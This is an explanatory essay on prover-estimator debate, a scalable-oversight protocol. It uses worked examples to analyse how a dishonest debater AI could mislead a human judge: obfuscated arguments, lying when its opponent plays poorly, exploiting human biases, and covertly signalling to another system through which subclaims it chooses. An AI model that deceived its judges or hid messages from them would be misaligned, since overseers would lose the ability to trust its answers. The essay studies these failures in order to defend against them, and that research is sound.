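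The drawback of longer debates is that all the early stakes have to be small. With five rounds of splitting and the same ρ, Alice's opening reward is at most 0.088. If Bob understates the probability of her answer by 40 points, he loses only 0.018 on average. The incentive still favors accurate estimates, but in training the randomness of the draws could hide it for a long time.

### What Bob can gain

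The table shows several ways for Bob to play the letter game, with Alice's average payoff in each round. Alice answers truthfully and makes the right calls throughout.

| Bob's estimates | Opening | Round 1 | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the letter, 100% for each subclaim | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 60%, then 73.3% for each subclaim | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| 60%, then 100% for each subclaim | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.533 |
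| 0%, then 33.3% for each subclaim | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 100%, then 73.3% for each subclaim | 0.444 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.711 |

Once Bob has said 60 percent, it makes no difference whether he corrects himself at once or waits for the person to do it. He does worse if he goes lower. In the last row, he starts with an accurate estimate and then understates the subclaims. Alice had called 100 percent "about right", so he gains nothing from the contradiction in round 1, and he loses 0.267 when the person answers.

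Bob loses the same 0.089 if he can't date the letter and sincerely says 60 percent, because the payoffs don't depend on whether he is lying or doesn't know. This is intended to give him a reason to find out what he can, but it also lets Alice profit from knowing things he has no way to learn. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving, a reader asked what happens when Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or her reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects there to be arguments that she can handle and Bob can't defend against.

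Bob's losses also depend on the majority rule. Suppose the claim about the letter holds only if all three subclaims are true, and the stakes stay the same. Bob can then divide his 40 percent of doubt evenly among three cases in which a single subclaim fails. He assigns each subclaim a probability of 86.7 percent, and Alice's total falls to 0.267 + 0 + 0.133 = 0.400. The false estimate then leaves Bob 0.044 better off. To be sure of her reward, Alice has to find an argument at least as stable as the one the stakes were set for.

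### What Alice can gain

If Alice says that the letter is not from before 1800 and Bob honestly says 100 percent, the draw never matches her answer. Bob makes no errors afterwards, so she can't make up the loss in this game and ends with zero instead of 0.444. A longer argument might contain a flaw that Bob can't locate, but a separate proof shows that he can still keep her gains from a false answer close to zero on average.

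Wrong calls don't help her either. When Bob has given the watermark 73.3 percent, she loses 0.267 by calling it "too high", when she could have won that amount. Calling it "about right" only gives up the gain. If Bob is fully honest, her calls have no effect in this game, because every result equals the estimate before it.

There is one exception, in which Alice earns more by answering falsely. Suppose Bob habitually says 20 percent for genuine letters. If Alice truthfully says yes, she can expect 0.089 from the opening and another 0.533 from the last round, because Bob has to give each subclaim about 46.7 percent to stay consistent. If she says no, she can expect 0.356 from the opening, because the draw now matches her answer 80 percent of the time. Nothing in the payoffs prevents her from then calling Bob's 20 percent too low and collecting the same 0.533. Her expected total is 0.889 with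 the false answer and 0.622 with the true one.

Alice gives her answer before she hears Bob's estimate, so this works only if she has learned his habits. It also stops working once Bob notices that Alice says no to genuine letters, because he can then say 100 percent and leave her with nothing, while a truthful Alice gets at least 0.444 whatever he does. The protocol guarantees that honesty gives Alice the highest reward when she commits to a way of playing and Bob finds the best reply to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Brown-Cohen and Irving recommend that training aim for it with Alice as the leader. If Bob learns too slowly to give good replies, training can reward Alice for false answers in the meantime.

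### When the human answer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the person judges the last subclaim correctly. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that Alice could exploit a systematic human bias, because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue.

In the letter game, suppose people reliably misread old watermarks and old ink, and would reject the subclaims about them although both are true. Bob gives a 100 percent probability that the letter is genuine, and Alice calls this too high. If Bob then sticks to the facts and gives every subclaim 100 percent, Alice picks the watermark, calls his number too high, and collects the full stake of 1 when the person says no. If he instead predicts what people will say and gives those two subclaims zero, his estimates imply that the letter is not genuine, and Alice collects 0.667 for the contradiction.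 He could have avoided both outcomes only by giving the letter zero at the start, before he knew which subclaims she would offer.

Irving agreed that bias is a big issue, but he traced it to a problem that exists even without debate. Debate is only a faster way to reach the conclusion that people would have reached, with the same mistakes, by judging every branch of the argument themselves.

Accurate probabilities also leave some of Alice's behaviour unchecked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who stay honest and on task may still disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript. When Bob gives all three subclaims the same probability, Alice's reward doesn't depend on which one she picks, so she could use the choice to signal to another system without earning less.

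### The same letter without probabilities

Li and colleagues object that a leader-follower guarantee is technically much weaker than a guarantee that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, and they think such equilibria are harder to reach in training. Their protocol works for the same class of problems, but it drops the probability estimates and goes back to letting Bob choose the subclaim.

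In this version of the letter game, Alice says that all three subclaims are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the subclaims at random, with equal chances, and a person judges it. If the letter is genuine and Alice has answered honestly, the person will confirm whichever subclaim Bob picks, so she always wins. If the letter is a later forgery, at least two of her three answers must be wrong, so Bob has at least a two in three chance of picking a wrong one.

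Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims combine, not which ones are false or how likely each one is. The chance of catching Alice is 1/ρ for each round of splitting, so it can fall to about 13 percent with five rounds, and the judge has to repeat the debate to be confident of exposing a false answer. The guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits Alice's gain from false answers only on average over many questions.

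## A composite number passed off as prime

Bob had an easy job in the letter game because he knew that all three subclaims were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for cases where Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't tell which of her subclaims is false. Their main example comes from Barnes and Christiano, who imagined a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is prime.

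A computer can show that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding those numbers. If an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2^(*N*−1) by *N* always leaves a remainder of 1. For *N* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of this check, takes only a moment even for a number with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder, and if the number is the product of two large random primes, no known method can do it on today's computers in a practical amount of time. The RSA cryptosystem depends on this difficulty.

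Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. In Barnes and Christiano's version, she splits the range of possible factors in two and says that neither part contains a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, uses more intervals. Suppose ten intervals cover the range from 2 to the square root of the number. The smaller prime factor must be in this range and the larger one can't be, so exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false. She sets the boundaries so that, as far as either AI can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the intervals.

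### When Bob must name the false subclaim

In the 2018 game, Bob has to choose one interval to dispute. Nine times out of ten he picks one without a factor, and from then on Alice is defending a true claim. If he guesses right, she splits that interval into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again, so his chance of being right in both rounds is one in a hundred. The game takes about three hundred rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test by division, so Bob wins about as often as someone who tries to guess the factor outright.

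The judge can't just take Bob's word that Alice's argument contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could then overturn any long proof by making the same claim. Bob argues that the Miller-Rabin test shows the number is composite, and that the test has been proved reliable. Alice can answer that one step of this proof must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. The judge then has two long arguments, each trusted by one debater and doubted by the other. Checking a few steps won't show who is right, because every step of Bob's proof is correct and so is almost every step of Alice's argument.

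Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about the test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. They were more concerned about arguments that look no different from honest ones, and they gave a method for building such arguments in formal logic.

To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks an unrelated statement *A* that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two subclaims, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". In formal logic, "if *A*, then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Exactly one subclaim is therefore false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. Alice can defend each subclaim in the same way with a new unrelated statement, which gives her four subclaims, again with exactly one false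 and each equally likely to be it. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, and Bob can only guess which one is false.

Barnes and Christiano's evidence that people can do something similar in ordinary language came from debates about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In the dishonest arguments, the early branches gave no clue which half contained the mistake. The honest arguments were also long. Two that the researchers had worked out less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each, and at the ends of the branches the debaters' estimates differed by at most a few points, such as 96 percent against nearly 100. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

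This evidence is only suggestive. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. The trick was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater could get by with ambiguity and evasion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a long argument only if random checks would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is not too long or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

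In a 2024 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving explore a way to expose Alice without finding the factor. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it too. The method needs questions that look like the original but whose answers Bob secretly knows, and he can't always make them. Some puzzles, for example, use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The solver gets one string and has to find a second so that the function turns the pair into an output fixed in advance. Bob can't start from a solution and build a puzzle around it, because any pair he made up would almost certainly give the wrong output.

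### What changes when Bob may state a probability

Barnes and Christiano already let debaters give probabilities in 2020 and rewarded them for accuracy. If Alice split the range in two, Bob could say that each half had a 50 percent chance of being free of factors, and that if one half was free of them, the other was not. These answers described his knowledge exactly, but the problem remained. After many splits, Bob would say 99.9 percent where Alice said 100, and the judge would have to check about a thousand claims to see why the difference mattered.

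In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to show that Bob's numbers are wrong. Bob runs the Miller-Rabin test and says there is a 0 percent chance that the number is prime, so Alice's false answer earns her no opening reward. She then presents her ten intervals. Bob gives a 10 percent probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. All ten imply that the number is composite, which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from this round. Under these estimates, each individual subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true.

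Alice picks an interval and has to say how Bob's 90 percent is wrong. Suppose for the moment that a person could look up whether it contains a factor. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which gives an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses every gain and loss, so the average is still zero. She could gain on average only if she knew something about where the factor is.

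In reality, the interval is still far too large to check, so Alice splits it into ten smaller ones. Bob gives 90 percent to the combination in which none contains a factor, and 1 percent to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one does. This agrees with his earlier 90 percent, and each subclaim now has a probability of 99 percent. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 of 100 cases and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average is again zero. At the next level, Bob says 99.9 percent. Bob never finds the factor, but Alice would have earned the full opening reward by admitting that the number is composite.

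As in the letter game, Bob would lose by treating the subclaims as independent. If each of the ten had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the number would have a 35 percent chance of being prime. Bob has just put that chance at 0 percent, so Alice could collect an average of 0.35 times the stake for that round.

### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

For factoring, the probabilities Bob should give are easy to see. The soundness proof has to cover every other argument Alice might make, including ones where nobody knows how likely each subclaim is. The proof uses a concept from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Dwork, Kim and colleagues, who studied what predictions need to pass every test in a given class.

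The test is a kind of guessing game, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains in general terms. A program receives a question together with an outcome, which comes either from the true probabilities or from the predicted ones. In the factoring debate, the question is a composite number and the outcome is a list of ten answers, one for each interval. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every program in the class,

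|P(program accepts a true outcome) − P(program accepts a predicted outcome)| ≤ *ε*.

The true list contains nine correct subclaims and one false one, and so does every list drawn from Bob's estimates. A program would have to know something about the factor to tell the true list from the drawn ones. If Bob had treated the subclaims as independent, the program could distinguish them by counting the false subclaims.

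Indistinguishability depends on which programs are used to test the predictions. Dwork and colleagues describe the case where these include every efficient computation, so that even the most sceptical scientist couldn't refute the predictions by observation alone. A program powerful enough to factor the number could still show that Bob's 90 percent was only a guess. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, nevertheless considers indistinguishability a likely goal for formal results about debate, because calculating exact probabilities takes exponential time in general, even for fairly small networks of connected claims.

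In the debate proof, the class of tests consists of small circuits that can consult Alice. Her reward in a round is one of these tests, since it depends only on the question, Bob's estimates, the outcome and her decisions. If she could consistently gain reward from Bob's errors, her strategy would be a program that distinguishes his estimates from the truth. Bob therefore only needs estimates that pass every test in this class.

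### Correcting one pattern at a time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist for any fixed Alice by describing how to build them:

1. Give every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. With ten subclaims there are 1,024 combinations, and each subclaim starts at 50 percent.
2. Look for a test whose average result on the true answers differs by at least *δ* from its average result on answers drawn from Bob's estimates.
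3. If there is one, move the estimates a little in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through many small corrections. At the start of the factoring debate, Alice could call any of Bob's 50 percent estimates too low and gain 0.4 on average, because 90 percent of the subclaims are true. The corrections remove this opportunity by raising Bob's estimates towards 90 percent.

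Alice may also know that numbers whose two prime factors lie close together are easy to factor. For example, 9,991 is 100² − 3², which is (100 − 3) × (100 + 3), or 97 × 103. In such a number, the smaller factor lies just below the square root, in the tenth interval. If Alice recognises these numbers, she can pick the tenth interval, call Bob's 90 percent too high and gain 0.9. Bob's circuit can run a copy of Alice to see what she would do with a given number. Whenever she would make this call, the corrections lower his estimate for the tenth interval, until her trick gains her almost nothing. Bob can therefore learn what Alice knows from the way she plays, without discovering the method himself.

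The construction must eventually stop, because a standard theorem limits how many times the estimates can fail a new test and be corrected. The printed proof gives a limit of 9 × 2^*q* / *δ*² corrections for *q* subclaims. With *δ* = 0.01, this is 720,000 corrections for three subclaims and about 92 million for ten. Each correction becomes part of the circuit that calculates Bob's estimates, so the circuit's size is also limited.

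Nobody can carry out this procedure for the problems debate is meant to solve. The second step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, and finding those answers would take an exponential amount of computation. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find him. For factoring, researchers could get the true answers by multiplying primes they already know, but most questions have no equivalent method. Training has to find a good Bob using the rewards from the debates themselves.

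### What Alice can still earn

Once Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, her average reward in any round is close to zero. If the true answers replaced the program's draw, her average would change by less than *δ*. What she would then earn depends on how far Bob's previous estimate was from the truth, and since that estimate also passed every test, it is less than *δ* as well. She therefore gains less than 2*δ* per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose *δ* so that all these small gains together stay below a margin *η*, which gives the soundness bound:

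Alice's average payoff < P(her answer is correct) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

Here *d* is the number of rounds of splitting and *ρ* is the stability the designer set the stakes for. The bound holds even if Alice's argument is not stable at all, which matters here because one false subclaim overturns the ten-interval argument.

With *ρ* = 1.5 and *d* = 5, the opening reward for a correct answer is about 0.088. If Alice lies about 10 percent of questions, she can earn at most 0.079 plus *η*, whereas she earns at least 0.088 if she is honest and her arguments are stable. Lying therefore earns her less when *η* is 0.001, but the theorem no longer rules out a gain from lying when *η* is 0.02. To rule out a gain from lying about even 1 percent of questions, *η* has to be below 0.00088.

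These are averages over many questions, so Alice may still gain from a false answer to a particular question. Suppose one number in a hundred has close factors that she can recognise. Gaining 0.9 on each of these raises her average by only 0.009, which is too small to force a correction when *δ* = 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe an analysis of averages is necessary here, but they have not proved it.

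### Is Bob's effort comparable to Alice's?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an honest Bob can win on average with computational effort comparable to that of a dishonest Alice. Their proof gives him a circuit whose size is of the order

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / *η*²,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits and any gate may consult Alice. The number of combinations, 2^*q*, enters three times. It determines how many corrections Bob may need, each correction has to deal with every combination, and he finally has to state a probability for each one. The size grows quickly with the number of subclaims:

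| Subclaims (*q*) | Combinations (2^*q*) | 2^(3*q*) | *q* × 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 10.7 billion |

The remaining factors are also large. With three subclaims per round, five rounds, a question of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text) and *η* = 0.00088, the formula gives about 50 trillion gates, not counting the constant factor that the proof leaves unspecified. If Alice is a language model, Bob might have to consult her trillions of times to answer one question.

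"Comparable" is fair as complexity theorists use the word. If *q* stays fixed, Bob's circuit grows only in proportion to the length of the question and the square of the number of rounds, whereas every known method of factoring becomes unmanageable as numbers get longer. But the word is misleading for anyone planning to train two language models with similar amounts of compute.

The formula gives an upper limit that covers every possible Alice, and Bob will often need a much smaller circuit. To give each of ten intervals 90 percent, for example, he only has to run the Miller-Rabin test and divide by ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large his circuit actually has to be. The designer can also lower the limit by choosing narrower arguments. Splitting the range in half each time, instead of into tenths, takes about 3.3 times as many rounds and so multiplies *d*² by 11, but it reduces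 the factor of 10.7 billion to 128.

An algorithm that Dwork and colleagues published in 2022 depends less on the number of combinations. The computation it needs grows in proportion to that number, but also grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice might use. For a neural network, this logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues preferred an algorithm whose computation doesn't depend on the size of the debaters, so they have to keep *q* small.

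### Why Bob has to come second

The size limit applies to a Bob built for one particular Alice. If she later learns to recognise numbers with close factors, a Bob built for her earlier self will still give the tenth interval 90 percent, and she can gain 0.9 each time. A new Bob with access to the new Alice can correct this, but she may then learn something else. The proof doesn't provide one Bob of this size who is safe against every Alice.

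For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she is always responding to an opponent who has had time to adapt. They also suggest two practical ways to get Bob's probability estimates. One is to ask a language model the same question many times and use the share of "true" answers as the probability. The other is to read the probability directly from how strongly the model favours the word "true" over "false".

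In the protocol of Li and colleagues, which doesn't use probabilities, Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice. The ten-interval argument has a sensitivity of 10 on their measure, which is equivalent to *ρ*, so Alice loses at once if the designer has set the limit below 10. If the limit is 10 or higher, Bob chooses at random and has only a one in ten chance per round of staying on the path to the factor. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about the subclaims only by asking for human judgements. With three rounds of ten-way splits, a judge would need at least 800 human answers to be right 90 percent of the time, even with help from an honest Bob.

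## A majority of drug studies and a chain of proof steps

When Alice claimed that a composite number was prime, Bob protected himself by spreading his doubt over ten intervals, so he could still rate each subclaim 90 percent likely. He can do the same to a correct argument. If Alice's true conclusion needs ten subclaims to hold at once, Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false and still give each subclaim a 90 percent probability. When a person checks one of them, his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

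Stability, written ρ, measures how much of a false estimate Bob can hide this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need it to prove completeness but not soundness.

### Forty studies out of sixty

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that a drug works because most studies favour it. Suppose forty of sixty studies favour the drug, and the rule is that it works if more than half do. Ten of the forty would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, since thirty out of sixty is not more than half.

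Suppose Bob can give each favourable study at most a probability *e* of being wrong. If *e* is 5 percent, he must give each one at least a 95 percent chance of being right. Under his estimates, the average number of wrong studies among the forty is then at most 40*e*. At least ten studies are wrong whenever the conclusion fails, so if it fails with probability *P*, the average is at least 10*P*. Therefore 10*P* is at most 40*e*, and *P* is at most 4*e*.

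Bob can reach this limit. He supposes that, with probability 4*e*, ten of the forty studies, picked at random, are all wrong. Each study is among the ten a quarter of the time, so its chance of being wrong is exactly *e*. The stability of the argument is therefore 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, Bob can lower the probability of the conclusion to 80 percent but no further.

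The number depends on how large the majority is:

| Studies in favour, out of 60 | Wrong studies needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 33 | 3 | 11 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |

An argument with a low ρ is more stable. Li and colleagues describe a case like the last row, in which 50 of 99 papers support a claim. A single bad paper among those 50 would reverse the result, so Bob has to check them all. They think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends this heavily on single pieces of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgement. Researchers who pool medical studies already take a similar precaution, called a sensitivity analysis, in which they drop one study at a time and see how much the result changes.

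### Steps that must all hold

A mathematical proof with *q* steps, by contrast, guarantees its conclusion only if every step is correct. Bob can suppose that whenever the conclusion fails, exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. If he gives each step a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion fails with probability *qe*. He can't make this probability any higher, because at least one step is wrong whenever the conclusion fails, and the probabilities for the individual steps add up to at most *qe*. So ρ equals *q*.

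If Bob gives each of ten steps a 1 percent chance of being wrong, he can lower the conclusion's probability to 90 percent by assuming that no two steps fail together. If he treated the steps as independent, the probability would be 90.4 percent, because some of the failures would overlap. With a hundred steps, 1 percent of doubt about each lets him call a correct theorem certainly false.

Only the defence of a proof is this fragile. Suppose a ten-step proof has one wrong step, and Alice, who knows which step it is, truthfully says the proof fails. To make the proof look valid, Bob has to claim that step is correct. Casting doubt on the other nine doesn't help him, so ρ is 1.

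### The definition in general

Let *z* be the list of true answers to the subclaims and *M* the rule that combines them. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every error *e* and every joint distribution over possible lists *z′*,

P(*z′* is wrong about subclaim *i*) ≤ *e* for every *i* implies P(*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρ × *e*.

This resembles the *K*-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, but it applies to one round of splitting at a time and lets Bob correlate the errors in any way.

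The same number appears as fractional block sensitivity in the theory of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes-or-no answers into a single yes or no. A sensitive block is a set of answers that reverses the result if all of them are reversed at once. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017) describes the calculation. Each sensitive block gets a weight between 0 and 1, and for any single answer, the weights of the blocks that contain it can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight this allows.

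For a chain of three true steps, each step is a block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 3. For a majority vote among three true subclaims, as in the letter game, two subclaims must be reversed to change the result. There are three possible pairs, and each subclaim belongs to two of them, so each pair gets a weight of one half and the total is 1.5.

This is the same as ρ because each weight, multiplied by *e*, can be read as the probability that exactly the answers in that block are wrong. The limit on the weights then means that Bob may doubt each subclaim by at most *e*, and the total becomes the probability that the conclusion is wrong. Bob's search for the best way to hide a false estimate is therefore the same linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve easily when the list of blocks is short.

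Kulkarni and Tal (2016) note in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that the measure matches, up to a constant factor, the number of answers a checker must look up to verify a claimed result by random sampling. In the drug example, suppose Alice says that forty of the sixty studies favour the drug when at most thirty do. At least ten of her forty must be wrong, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of catching her. Li and colleagues base their probability-free protocol on this fact. When the subclaims are not all alike, the solution of a closely related linear program determines how often Bob should pick each one.

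### Stakes that don't fit the argument

The stakes of a prover-estimator debate have to match the stability of Alice's argument. In one mismatched example from the letter game, the stakes were set for a ρ of 1.5 and three subclaims all had to hold. Bob's false estimate of 60 percent lowered Alice's average total from 0.444 to 0.400.

He can make her lose more by contradicting himself. Suppose he gives the conclusion 60 percent and then gives each subclaim 66.7 percent, with exactly one of them false every time. His new estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice had correctly called 60 percent too low, but the program now draws "false" and she loses 0.667 × 0.6, or 0.400. She wins 0.333 in the last round, when the person confirms a subclaim, and the opening adds 0.267, so her average total is only 0.200.

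The table gives Alice's average total when all three subclaims are required and all three are true. As in the letter game, there is one round of splitting. The second column uses the stakes from the letter game, and the third uses stakes set for a ρ of 3, the correct value here.

| Bob's estimates | Stakes set for ρ = 1.5 | Stakes set for ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for the conclusion, 100% for each subclaim | 0.444 | 0.111 |
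| 60%, then 86.7% for each subclaim | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 60%, then 66.7% for each subclaim | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0%, then 66.7% for each subclaim | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Honesty is Bob's worst option in the table with the wrong stakes, since Alice's gain is his loss, but it is his best option with the right stakes. With the right stakes, it also no longer matters to Bob whether he follows his 60 percent with 86.7 or 66.7 percent for each subclaim, because he loses whatever he gained by exaggerating his doubts in round 1 once the person answers.

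Alice pays for this safety. If Bob is honest, her reward for a true answer falls from 0.444 to 0.111.

### Why honesty pays at every depth

The proof of completeness applies the same bookkeeping to any number of rounds. Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and let *E*(*k*) be the error in the number under dispute in round *k*. The error in Bob's first estimate is then *E*(*d*), or *e* for short. Alice knows the truth, always says correctly whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and always picks the subclaim about which he is most wrong. Her average rewards are:

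- *r*ᵈ⁺¹ × (1 − *e*) from the opening, because the draw matches her answer less often the further Bob is from the truth.
- At least *r*ᵏ × (*E*(*k*) − ρ*E*(*k*−1)) from round *k*. Bob's old number is wrong by *E*(*k*), and stability limits the error that his new estimates imply to ρ*E*(*k*−1).
- *E*(0) from the last round, when a person's answer replaces the draw.

The designer sets *r* to 1/ρ. In round *k*, Bob's new error then costs Alice at most *r*ᵏ⁻¹ × *E*(*k*−1), which is exactly what she collects for that same error one round later. With two rounds of splitting, for instance, everything after the opening adds up to at least

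*r*²*E*(2) − *r**E*(1) + *r**E*(1) − *E*(0) + *E*(0) = *r*²*E*(2).

All the errors in between cancel, and only the first one counts. For any *d*, Alice's average total is at least

*r*ᵈ⁺¹ + (*r*ᵈ − *r*ᵈ⁺¹) × *e*.

Because the game is zero-sum, an error of *e* changes Bob's total by at most (*r*ᵈ⁺¹ − *r*ᵈ) × *e*. That bound is negative whenever ρ is above 1, so Bob does best with an accurate first estimate. In the letter game, the formula gives Alice 0.444 + 0.222 × 0.4, or 0.533, as before. The sum printed in the paper has a sign error and an index error, but the final expression is the same.

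The argument holds however much computing power Bob has, because it relies only on how the payoffs add up. But it assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she offers. Irving explained why this assumption matters in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen. One can rewrite almost any calculation as an algebraic formula and treat the formula's values at a great many points as separate pieces of evidence about the result. The resulting argument would be extremely stable, but Alice might be unable to calculate those values.

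### Ninety-five correct answers out of a hundred

Completeness means that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Soundness means that a lying Alice earns less than that, apart from a small margin η, if Bob replies well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two properties into a statement about trained debaters.

Let ε be a small share of questions, such as 1 percent. Suppose Alice's arguments are stable for all but a share ε of the questions, and she can answer every subclaim for all but another share ε. Suppose also that training has brought the two AIs close to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Alice then answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 percent when ε is 1 percent.

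Two of the margin's five parts cover the questions for which she lacks a stable argument or doesn't know all the answers. One covers η, which the theorem sets to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. The last two allow for imperfect training, since each AI may fall short of its best payoff by up to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

This allowance for imperfect training can be very small. If ε is 1 percent and Alice splits her claim five times, it is 0.00088 when ρ is 1.5, but 0.0000024 when ρ is 4. The last stake is 1 in both cases, so when ρ is 4, training has to find differences of about two millionths in a game where a single answer can change the score by a large fraction of a point. Bob's job also gets harder, because the size of his circuit in the proof grows with 1/η². Raising ρ from 1.5 to 4 makes the circuit about 130,000 times larger.

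The theorem also depends on Bob receiving more training updates than Alice, because it does not cover an Alice who plays against an outdated Bob.

The June 2025 preprint suggests that researchers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. With a ρ of 1.5, five rounds of splitting and an η of 0.00088, a payoff of 0.080 would mean she is right about at least 90 percent of the questions, because she could not have earned that much with more false answers. But this holds only if Bob is as good as the soundness proof requires. A weak Bob also raises her payoff, so a researcher who sees a high payoff still has to rule out that Bob is making mistakes.

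### The reward shrinks with every round

Alice's guaranteed reward for a true answer is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which falls quickly in deep debates:

| ρ | One round of splitting | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.0039 | 0.00024 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 0.000001 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. For the drug example with five levels, that is about a thousand.

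Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much evidence the debate covers. Suppose the conclusion about the drug rests on sixty studies, each study on sixty measurements, and each measurement on sixty observations, with a two-thirds majority at each level. A person checking everything would make 216,000 judgements. In the debate, ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, so ρᵈ is only 64.

There is no such saving for a proof. The natural way to debate one is to split it in half repeatedly. Both halves must hold each time, so ρ is 2. A proof with about 260,000 (2¹⁸) steps takes eighteen rounds, and training would need roughly as many debates as the proof has steps. The honest Alice's guaranteed reward would be one part in half a million, which would be very hard to detect among the random draws. Splitting the proof into more pieces at once doesn't help, because ρ rises with the number of pieces. A cleverer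 protocol wouldn't help much either, because the lower bound Li and colleagues proved is also of the order of ρᵈ.

Barnes made a related objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the examples she had first used to describe the problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept long honest arguments, including ones where every step has to be right. She also found the reference to avoiding obfuscation in the paper's title a bit misleading.

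Her objection to the current protocol is fair. The protocol defeats a lying Alice who uses an obfuscated argument, but it also gives almost no reward to an honest Alice whose only argument for a true answer is a long chain. Brown-Cohen and Irving say this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, since people would lose some true answers but would not be led to believe false ones.

### The error in the 2025 theorem

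The June 2025 preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses their correction. All three later worked with Brown-Cohen on the protocol without probabilities.

The preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's estimate for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. An argument was stable if shifting all of these by less than ε always shifted the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ times ε. The theorem set ρ to one half, so the conclusion had to be more certain than its parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with 95 percent. Barnes pointed out that this requirement ruled out every argument in which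 errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps.

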